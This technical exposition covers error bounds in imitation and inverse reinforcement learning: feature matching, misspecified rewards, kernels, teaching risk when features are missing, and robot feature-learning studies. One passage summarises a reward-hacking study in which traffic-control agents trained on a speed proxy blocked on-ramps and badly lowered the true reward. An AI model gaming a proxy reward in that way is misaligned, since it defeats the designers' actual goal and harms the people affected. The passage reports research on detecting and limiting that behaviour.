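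Over all the rooms, plain matching takes the wrong action about 13% of the time after 200 demonstrations, compared with 7% for a learner that copies where it can and guesses elsewhere. After 10,000 demonstrations, the error rates are 2% and nearly zero. Li and colleagues report a lower bound by Xu and colleagues, under which one version of plain matching needs on the order of |S|/ε² demonstrations when total rewards lie between 0 and 1. A later algorithm from the same line of work interacts with the environment instead of relying on known dynamics, and it achieves |S|H^1.5/ε demonstrations for deterministic experts and rewards of up to 1 per step.

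For random experts, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that the expected loss of a learner that copies the observed frequencies falls like 1/m, up to a logarithm. This is consistent with the coin example because the expected loss is an average over batches of demonstrations. After 65 demonstrations, a learner that copies the coin's observed frequency is typically off by about 6 in value, but it is as likely to earn too much as too little, so its expected loss is exactly zero. The guarantee for feature matching concerns the single batch that the learner has, and for that batch the error still shrinks only like 1/√m.

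## When the reward is only approximately linear

A designer rarely knows that the true reward is an exact weighted sum of the chosen features. The expert may value two situations with the same features slightly differently. The guarantee still holds when the mismatch is small, but with an extra error term that more demonstrations do not reduce.

### The extra term

Let w be the allowed weights that fit the true reward best, and write

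R(s) = w·φ(s) + ρ(s), with |ρ(s)| ≤ ε_R in every state.

The residual ρ(s) is whatever the features miss. Substituting this reward into the definition of value gives

V(π) = w·μ(π) + E[ρ(s₀) + γρ(s₁) + γ²ρ(s₂) + …].

The last part lies between −ε_R/(1−γ) and ε_R/(1−γ), because the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ). The performance gap is therefore w·(μ_E − μ(π)), which feature matching keeps below ε, plus the expert's residual total minus the learner's. That difference is largest if the expert collects ε_R at every step and the learner collects −ε_R, so

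gap ≤ ε + 2ε_R/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 2 out of a maximum value of 100. This is the reward entry in the error budget above.

Abbeel and Ng state without proof that the learner does worse than the expert by at most O(‖ρ‖_∞), where ‖ρ‖_∞ is the largest residual. The O notation omits a constant factor of 2/(1−γ), which is 200 when γ = 0.99. With a largest residual of 0.01, the bound on the loss is therefore 2, not the 0.01 that a factor near 1 would give. Syed and Schapire include the horizon factor explicitly in their theorem.

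Abbeel and Ng call the loss a "graceful degradation of performance", which is fair if we compare it with the maximum value. The extra loss is at most 2ε_R times that maximum, whatever the discount factor. With γ = 0.999 and ε_R = 0.01, it can reach 20, but the maximum value is 1,000.

### A case that attains the bound

Suppose a road has two lanes, and the only feature equals 1 in both. The true reward is 0.01 per step in the left lane and −0.01 in the right. Any linear reward is the same in both lanes, so the best fit is a weight of 0, with residuals of 0.01 and −0.01.

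The expert spends the whole run in the left lane and the learner spends it in the right. Both have a feature total of 100, so the match is perfect, but the expert earns 1 and the learner −1. The gap of 2 is exactly what the bound allows. (If every run starts in a neutral state and the choice of lane takes effect one step later, the gap is 1.98.)

Every demonstration in this example has the same feature total, so the learner knows μ_E exactly after one demonstration, and more would add no information. If the learner sees only feature totals, the smallest upper bound on its loss that it can guarantee is 1, whichever lane the expert prefers. It achieves this by spending half its time in each lane. A learner that sees which lane the expert uses could copy that choice, so behavioural cloning has no representation error.

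### Where the residual matters

The bound assumes that the expert and the learner are never in the same state. If they often are, the loss is smaller. Let d_π(s) be the discounted time that policy π spends in state s, and d_E(s) the expert's. Ho and colleagues write the value of a policy as the sum over states of this time multiplied by the reward. Applied to the residual, the same identity gives

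extra loss = sum over s of [d_E(s) − d_π(s)] × ρ(s).

States where both policies spend equal time add nothing to the extra loss, however large their residuals. If the learner spends 10 of its 100 discounted steps in different states from the expert, the absolute differences in time add up to 20, so with ε_R = 0.01 the extra loss is at most 0.2.

A constant residual also drops out, because both policies have 100 discounted steps in total. Only the spread of the residual matters, so the extra loss is at most

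(largest residual − smallest residual)/(1−γ).

Suppose the residual always lies between 0.04 and 0.06 because no combination of the features can represent a constant. The original bound is then 12, which is more than the error allowance in the running example, while the bound based on the spread is 2.

The constant cancels only if all runs have the same discounted length. Suppose a delivery ends on arrival, and the features miss a constant reward of 0.05 per step. A robot that takes 50 steps collects about 1.5 more from this constant than a robot that takes 10, so the residual favours slow deliveries.

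In the 64-region grid, feature matching limits the loss that the residual can cause in each region. Suppose the true reward is 0.02 per step higher in the northern half of one region than in the southern half, and exactly linear everywhere else. If the expert spends 30 discounted steps in that region, a learner that matches it exactly also spends 30 there. The loss is largest if the expert spends all of them in the north and the learner spends all of them in the south, which gives 30 × 0.02 = 0.6.

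### Why a small average error is not enough

If a designer checks how well a weighted sum of the features describes value only in the states the expert visits, the result can be misleading, because the learner may spend its time in other states.

Suppose one region of the grid has some muddy cells, where the true reward is 0.1 lower than its linear approximation. The expert and the learner each spend 40 discounted steps in the region, but the expert spends only 1 of them in the mud, while the learner spends 30. Over the expert's time, the residual averages only 0.001 in size. Using that figure in place of ε_R would give a bound of 0.2, but the learner loses 29 × 0.1 = 2.9. The bound based on the spread of the residual is 10, which is valid but pessimistic.

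A bound between these two combines the residual on the expert's states with a measure of how differently the learner spends its time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

extra loss ≤ σ_ρ × √χ²/(1−γ),

where σ_ρ is the standard deviation of the residual over the expert's time. The chi-squared divergence χ² compares the fractions of time p_π(s) and p_E(s) that the learner and the expert spend in each state:

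χ² = (sum over s of p_π(s)²/p_E(s)) − 1.

The χ² divergence is zero if the learner's and expert's fractions agree, and it grows quickly if the learner often visits states that the expert rarely does. Grouping the cells into muddy and dry ones gives χ² = 0.3²/0.01 + 0.7²/0.99 − 1 ≈ 8.5 and σ_ρ ≈ 0.01. The bound is then 2.9, which equals the actual loss. If the expert had avoided the mud completely, χ² would be infinite and the bound would give no guarantee. That is appropriate, because the expert's states would contain no information about mud.

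*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same χ² divergence to study reward hacking, where a policy does well on the reward it was trained on but badly on the designer's real goal. It assumes that the training reward, or proxy, has correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. If a new policy has the same proxy return as the base policy, its average true reward per step can be lower by at most √((1−r²)χ²)/r standard deviations (Theorem 5.1). For r = 0.99 and χ² = 8.5, this bound is still about 0.42 standard deviations.

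In one of their tests, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on the proxy alone blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely, and the median true reward fell from the base policy's −2,280 to −57,380. Penalizing the χ² divergence between the trained and base policies' state-action occupancy measures raised the median to −1,150.

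In a test on insulin dosing, penalizing departures from the base policy's actions did not improve the true reward. The best such penalty gave a true reward of −73,400, compared with −72,600 for the base policy and −47,600 for the χ² penalty on occupancy. A small change in dosing can eventually produce very different glucose levels, and comparing actions alone misses that difference.

Feature matching is less exposed to this problem than training on a proxy, because it keeps every total near the expert's instead of maximising one of them. But when two policies have the same totals, it does not favour the less muddy one. A penalty on differences in occupancy would, but it would require estimating the expert's occupancy in much more detail.

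Laidlaw and colleagues also object to assuming a uniform bound such as ε_R, because they find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. The same objection applies to feature matching. Demonstrations don't contain the true reward, so they can't show whether such a bound holds, and the designer has to set ε_R from knowledge of the task.

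### How many features to use

Adding features can only improve the best fit, provided that the old weights remain allowed. The number of demonstrations needed also seems to grow slowly. Under the 1-norm convention, going from 64 features to 4,096 raises ln(2k/δ) from 7.8 to 12.0, and the number of demonstrations from 1,570 to 2,400.

The limit on the weights causes the difficulty. Suppose the 4,096 new features replace the 64 regions with blocks of 2 by 2 cells. A reward of 0.3 throughout one old region now needs a weight of 0.3 on each of 64 blocks, which adds up to 19.2, so a limit of 1 excludes a reward that it used to allow. Raising the limit to 64 allows all the old rewards again, but any error in the feature totals can then cause a loss of reward up to 64 times as large. The number of demonstrations required rises by a factor of 64², to 9.8 million.

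Syed and Schapire define the representation error ε_R using only the allowed weights, so a tight limit on the weights can also make it large. The closing-speed reward in the earlier example was exactly linear in two car speeds, but with weights of −10 and 10. With a limit of 1 on the 1-norm, the best fit is off by at least 0.45 in some state. A limit of 20 reduces ε_R to zero but requires about 350,000 demonstrations. Adding closing speed as a third feature also reduces ε_R to zero, and 960 demonstrations are enough.

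For features that mark separate blocks of a grid, it is more natural to let each weight take any value between 0 and 1. The allowed weight vectors then form a cube with 2^k corners, in place of the 2k corners under the 1-norm limit. The same argument as before, applied to these corners, requires

m ≥ 2/(ε(1−γ))² × [k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]

demonstrations. This is about 9,500 for 64 features and 568,000 for 4,096. The number of features has come back out of the logarithm, because the guarantee now covers exponentially many independent ways of rewarding the blocks.

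Suppose the true reward rises steadily from 0 at the western edge of the grid to 1 at the eastern edge. Larger blocks describe this reward less accurately, but smaller blocks require more demonstrations. The table splits a total error allowance of ε = 10 between the two kinds of error.

| Block size in cells | Features | Loss from poor fit, at most | Left for sampling error | Demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
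| 16 × 16 | 64 | 11.8 | none | no number suffices |
| 8 × 8 | 256 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 179,000 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 244,000 |
| 2 × 2 | 4,096 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 670,000 |
| 1 × 1 | 16,384 | 0 | 10 | 2.3 million |

Of these choices, 256 features need the fewest demonstrations, even though the poor fit uses more than half the allowance. A designer who suspected that only the east–west position matters could do far better with a single feature, the column number divided by 127. This feature fits the reward exactly with a weight of 1, and about 740 demonstrations are enough.

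In the extreme case discussed earlier, every state-action pair has its own feature, so any reward is a weighted sum of features. Abbeel and Ng therefore consider linearity a fairly unrestrictive assumption if the feature set is rich enough. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that a sufficiently large class of cost functions would "open up the possibility of exact imitation". Both are right about what such a class can express, but the last row of the table shows the drawback in a small grid, and a continuous world would have infinitely many states that each need a feature.

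### Kernels and neural networks

The designer does not have to choose between a short list of features and a separate feature for every state. The reward can instead belong to some other class 𝓡, such as all the functions that a given neural network can represent. Let Δ_m(𝓡) be the largest difference, over all rewards in the class, between the average return in m demonstrations and the expert's true value. If the learner minimises its worst-case gap to the demonstrations, then

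gap ≤ 2Δ_m(𝓡) + 2ε_R/(1−γ),

where ε_R is now the distance from the true reward to the nearest one in 𝓡. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the first term for rewards inside the class and point out that the result extends to any class for which one can bound Δ_m(𝓡). The second term follows from the same derivation as for linear rewards. A richer class usually increases the first term and reduces the second.

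We can build a rich class of rewards from a kernel, a function K(s, s′) that measures how similar two states are. Each reward is a weighted sum of similarities to reference states, or a limit of such sums. It is still a linear reward w·φ(s), but possibly with infinitely many features, chosen so that φ(s)·φ(s′) = K(s, s′).

Bounds that contain k do not apply when there are infinitely many features, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's variance bound contains only lengths and variances. They state it for finitely many features, but the inequality behind it also holds for infinitely many. If every state has similarity 1 to itself, each feature vector has length 1. If the weights also have 2-norm at most 1, the worst-case count for the running example is again about 3,500.

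Here too, the weights may need a higher limit, which raises the count. Suppose two states have similarity 0.99, so their feature vectors are √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14 apart. If their rewards differ by 1, the weight vector must have length at least 1/0.14 ≈ 7. Allowing weights of that length raises the count from 3,500 to about 150,000. Kernel methods therefore work best when similar states have similar rewards.

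Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, applied a kernel-based reward to games with very many players, each reacting to the overall distribution of the others. In a traffic-routing game where drivers' preferences reverse depending on the state, the kernel method's error in recovering the policy was less than a tenth that of a linear reward with a similar number of parameters. Reversing preferences are a hard case for a linear reward, so the advantage may be smaller in other tasks.

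Using a kernel still requires an assumption about the reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) assumes that the expert's reward lies in the space of functions that the kernel generates, and describes this as the counterpart of assuming a linear reward. If the reward lies outside this space, the ε_R term returns.

For neural networks, theorists usually measure the size of the class by its covering number, the smallest number of reward functions such that every reward in the class is within η of one of them in every state. The proof applies a concentration inequality to each of these functions and then adds an allowance for η, which works exactly like a small representation error. The logarithm of the covering number, ln N_𝓡, replaces the feature count, as in Li and colleagues' bound of order σ_E² ln N_𝓡/ε², given earlier. That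 bound also has a term ln N_𝓡/ε, which remains even if the expert's return never varies. Their theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class, so a designer who doubts this has to add the ε_R term.

These counts are far too large to explain how well neural networks do in practice. A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^16,000 rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the running numbers, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound require about 2.2 million demonstrations. The covering number can be much smaller, since many parameter settings produce nearly the same reward, but it is hard to calculate for a real network. In Li and colleagues' robot experiments, 64 demonstrations were enough to nearly match the expert's performance on the humanoid.

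Zhou and colleagues reduce the number of demonstrations needed for accuracy ε to order H ln N_𝓡/ε for tasks of H steps, but only for their regularised objective. They also assume that the reward class is convex (contains every average of its members), which is often false for the rewards a fixed neural network can represent. If the strength α of their penalty on large rewards is small, the number of demonstrations grows like H ln N_𝓡/(αε). The penalty can distort the result by up to αH/2, so keeping this distortion below ε requires α to be at most 2ε/H. With α at that limit, the number of demonstrations is of order H² ln N_𝓡/ε², the usual rate for the ordinary performance gap.

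A richer reward class also makes planning harder when the dynamics are unknown. Zhou and colleagues' learner estimates the value of each action with a second class of functions, which must represent the action values under every reward in 𝓡. Enlarging 𝓡 may therefore require enlarging the second class, which raises the number of interactions with the environment needed, as well as the number of demonstrations.

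## When features that matter are missing

The bounds in the last section are useful when the features miss only a little of the reward, but sometimes they miss a lot. For example, a human driver may watch whether a pedestrian has noticed the car, while the car's features, which come from distance sensors and cameras, don't include this. The car can then match the human's total for every feature and still drive much worse.

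Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, still assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k features, but only the expert knows all of them. In each state s, the learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a fixed matrix. Each row of A defines one of the learner's features, which can be a single true feature or a combination of several, as when one sensor responds to both cars and cyclists.

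### Teaching risk

A change v in the feature totals is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. Haug and colleagues scale the true weight vector w to have 2-norm 1 and split it into an invisible part and a part perpendicular to every invisible direction. The teaching risk is the length of the invisible part. If A picks out some of the features, the teaching risk is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the features it omits. The teaching risk is 0 if the learner can express the true reward exactly, and 1 if w is entirely invisible.

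Suppose the learner's policy π matches the expert to within ε in the learner's own view, so that ‖A(μ_E − μ(π))‖₂ < ε. Theorem 1 of the paper then gives

gap < ε/σ(A) + teaching risk × diameter.

The diameter is the largest 2-norm distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector with no invisible part.

The proof splits the difference x = μ_E − μ(π) into an invisible part x_h and a perpendicular part x_v. Since A maps x_h to zero, Ax = Ax_v, so the length of x_v is at most ‖Ax‖₂/σ(A), which is less than ε/σ(A). The weight vector w has length 1, so x_v changes the value by less than ε/σ(A). Only the invisible part of w contributes to the inner product with x_h, so by Cauchy–Schwarz x_h changes the value by at most the teaching risk times the length of x_h. That length is at most the diameter, and adding the two bounds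 gives the theorem.

More demonstrations shrink only the first term. In the 64-region grid the diameter can reach 141, so a teaching risk of 0.1 can add as much as 14 to the bound, more than the whole error allowance of 10.

The first term can also be large when the teaching risk is zero. Suppose the reward depends on two features and the learner has one sensor, which reports their sum. A second sensor, which reports the first feature plus 0.9 times the second, brings the teaching risk to zero, because the two readings together determine both features. But the sensors respond almost identically, so σ(A) is only 0.051, and matching the readings to within 10 limits the loss only to 195. (As before, changing the units of all the readings makes no difference if ε changes with them.)

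### A five-cell corridor

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells, each with its own feature. The agent starts each run in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step, turning back when it reaches an end. The weights are (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) scaled to length 1, or about (−0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32, 0.63). The values below use γ = 0.99.

The optimal policy walks right and then alternates between the last two cells, which earns 46.6. Its mirror image walks left, alternates between the first two cells and earns −46.6. Both spend 0.59 discounted steps in the middle cell, so a learner whose only feature is presence in that cell can't distinguish them. It can match an optimal expert's expectation for that feature exactly and still earn the lowest value of any policy.

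A lower-reward demonstration is safer. Suppose the expert walks to the middle cell and then alternates between it and the fourth cell, which earns 15.5. No policy can spend more time in the middle cell, so a learner that matches its total time there must also return every second step. At worst, the learner steps left each time instead of right and earns −15.5. Haug and colleagues therefore call this the better policy to teach in the worst case. But if the learner is equally likely to pick a policy or its mirror image, both demonstrations lead to an average reward of zero.

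The table shows what happens as the learner sees more cells, assuming that it matches the expert exactly in its own view.

| Cells the learner sees | Teaching risk | Loss the theorem allows | Learner's worst value, optimal expert | Learner's worst value, modest expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | 1 | 98 | −46.6 | −15.5 |
| Middle and last | 0.77 | 76 | 46.6 | −15.5 |
| First, middle and last | 0.45 | 44 | 46.6 | −15.5 |

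Once the learner sees the last cell, it does better by imitating the optimal expert than the modest one. Only the optimal policy spends the maximum possible time in that cell, so a learner that matches the optimal expert's time there must follow the same policy and loses nothing. The theorem still allows a loss of 76 because its bound must hold for every expert, including the modest one. With three visible cells, a learner that imitates the modest expert can lose 31, which is much closer to the bound of 44.

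The number of features the learner has is a poor guide to its teaching risk. A single sensor that reports the agent's position, from −2 at the left end to 2 at the right, is proportional to the true reward and gives a risk of zero. The teaching risk can also be high when the missing feature does no harm. If all the reward in the 64-region grid is in one region and the learner sees only the other 63, its teaching risk is 1. But the 64 totals always add up to 100, so a learner that matches 63 of them also matches the last. Giving the learner another feature that always equals 1 accounts for this fixed sum and reduces the risk to zero.

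### Experiments with random views

Haug and colleagues also ran tests on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features, one for each 2-by-2 block of cells. They drew random reward weights for each trial and gave the learner a random matrix A with 1 to 100 rows. The learner then used Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm to match an optimal expert.

The lower the teaching risk, the less the learners' performance varied. Many learners with a high risk also did well, and Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative in general. A high risk hurt performance less when the discount factor was closer to 1. They reason that with little discounting, a learner only needs to know where some rewarding block is, even a distant one, while heavy discounting makes it important to find reward quickly.

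If the directions the learner sees are chosen uniformly at random, the squared teaching risk averages 1 minus the fraction of dimensions it sees. Even a learner that sees 90 of 100 dimensions therefore has a typical teaching risk of about 0.32.

The expert can reduce the risk by teaching the learner a new feature, which adds a row to A. For a robot, this might mean installing a sensor. The paper's algorithm repeatedly teaches whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most. In the corridor, a learner that sees only the middle cell would first learn about one of the two ends. In a 10 by 10 grid with a few very good and very bad blocks, the algorithm usually taught the learner about one of those blocks first.

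Haug and colleagues compared this greedy method with two others on 100 random grids, with 70 teachable features and γ = 0.9. Teaching features in random order did significantly worse. The other method simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature in turn and taught the one that gave the best performance. It did slightly better than the greedy method, but it took far longer and requires the expert to know which algorithm the learner uses.

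The greedy method also requires knowing w, because the teaching risk can't be calculated without it. An expert who could teach any feature would teach the true reward as one feature and reduce the risk to zero. Haug and colleagues exclude this by fixing a list of teachable features, since sensors cost money and human learners need features they can understand. A designer who doesn't know w learns little from the definition, because whenever A hides anything, some reward has a teaching risk of 1.

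### Whether the learner can notice

The learner can't tell from the quality of the match that features are missing. In the corridor, a learner that has walked to the wrong end still matches the expert's only feature total exactly. It might notice, though, that no reward it can express explains the expert's behaviour.

Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero and the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, then an optimal expert looks suboptimal under every nonzero reward the learner can express.

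For example, suppose the achievable feature expectations form a disc of radius 50, and the learner sees only the horizontal coordinate. If w = (0.6, 0.8), the teaching risk is 0.8, and the optimal expert is 30 to the right of the centre and 40 above it. If the learner believes the reward is for being further right, it sees that the expert could have gone 20 further, and if it believes the reward is for being further left, the expert looks even worse. A learner that matches the expert's horizontal coordinate might end up 40 below the centre instead of 40 above it, and so lose 0.8 × 80 = 64 in reward.

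As the teaching risk falls, the expert's apparent shortfall shrinks faster than the learner's possible loss, so it becomes a weaker warning. At a teaching risk of 0.1, the expert appears to fall short by only 0.25, while the learner can still lose 1. The paper's Theorem 2 gives an upper limit on the apparent shortfall under the most favourable visible reward, and this limit goes to zero with the teaching risk. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the shortfall will be large enough to notice.

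The smoothness assumption also fails in every finite MDP, because the achievable feature expectations form a solid with flat faces and corners, and the policy at a corner is optimal for many weight vectors. Suppose the weights in the corridor are instead proportional to (0, −0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), and the learner again sees only the middle cell. The optimal policy alternates between the middle and fourth cells. This policy is also optimal for a reward that depends only on the middle cell, so the expert looks rational to the learner. Yet the learner can match the expert exactly on the middle-cell feature by stepping left instead of right, and earn 40 less reward.

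Even when the expert looks suboptimal, the learner has to decide whether a feature is missing or the expert is careless. If the expert's true shortfall is known to lie in some range, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) measures how far its apparent shortfall under a candidate reward lies outside that range. In the disc with a risk of 0.8, an expert known to be within 5 of the optimum appears to be 20 short under the best visible reward of length 1, which is 15 outside the range. A learner with that prior knowledge could conclude that a feature is missing, but without it, carelessness explains the data just as well.

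*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea in a test for robots. The test assumes that a person chooses a motion of cost C with probability proportional to e^(−βC), where C is a weighted sum of the robot's features. A large β means the person reliably picks low-cost motions, and β = 0 means they move at random. The robot estimates β together with the weights, and if β is low for every possible set of weights, it concludes that its features can't explain what the person did.

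They tried this on a robot arm that carried a cup and had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table gave the right weights and a high β, while a real person's less exact demonstration gave the right weights and a somewhat lower β. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, all weights came out about equally plausible and β was very low. The test can still fail when the known features happen to explain the motion fairly well, because the missing feature's effect is then treated as noise. It would not detect a problem in the corridor example where the expert looks perfectly rational.

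*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for finding features that the robot has but the demonstrator neglected. It assumes that a feature varies little between demonstrations if the person is paying attention to it, and a lot otherwise. The robot compares each feature's variance with simulated examples, tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the learned reward's score by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. Both changes are small. The explanations always named the right feature, so the study tested whether explaining helps, not whether the robot can detect neglected features.

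In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks people to choose between two motions that differ in the neglected features. After five questions in simulation, this did 13% better than a standard way of choosing questions, averaged over 20 settings. Both methods need a list of candidate features that already includes the neglected one, so neither can find a feature that is missing from A.

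### Adding the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help when β is low. The person then guides the robot's arm from places where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to places where it is weak. A neural network learns a quantity that falls along each of these paths, and the robot adds this quantity to its features. This adds a row to A without anyone needing to know w. In tests on a real arm and in a simulated user study, the learned rewards generalised better than those from a method that learned from full demonstrations, and people had to provide much less input.

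Arm movements can be ambiguous, however. If a cup stands next to the laptop, an arm that moves away from one also moves away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the person move the objects instead, while the robot repeats the same motion. In their test with a laptop and a cup, none of the four models learned from arm movements alone that only the laptop mattered. When the person moved the laptop, one of the models learned a feature close to the true one. The researchers produced the training examples themselves, so the test doesn't show how well other people can do this.

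A language model can also propose the missing feature. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a language model receives the person's demonstration and the best motion under the robot's current reward. It names a feature that could explain the difference and writes code to compute it. The robot then relearns the weights, and the process repeats until its motion is close enough to the demonstration. The simulated tests, though, measured this closeness in the true features, which a real learner doesn't have. Peng, Li and colleagues say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is behaving as desired.

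*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method that starts from a person's complaint, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model can then add a feature, broaden one (from laptops to all electronics) or remove one that seems irrelevant. In small navigation tasks scored from 0 to 1, this method and the 2024 method, which only adds features, both scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature. When the task required all three kinds of edit, the new method scored 0.99 and the older one 0.69.

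Removing a feature deletes a row of A, which raises the teaching risk if the true reward depends on something only that row captured. Adding a row never raises the risk. The language model uses common sense to decide which features are irrelevant, and the researchers say this breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The method also relies on a person to notice that something is wrong. The 12 participants in its study saw the robot's motion next to the desired one, which made any mismatch much easier to spot.

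*GRACE* (2025) does not use a fixed list of features. A language model writes the whole reward function as a program, using examples of both expert and undesirable behaviour, and adds new components as it searches for a better fit. The program can still use only the information in the recordings. If the car's sensors never capture whether the pedestrian has looked up, the designer has to add a sensor that does.
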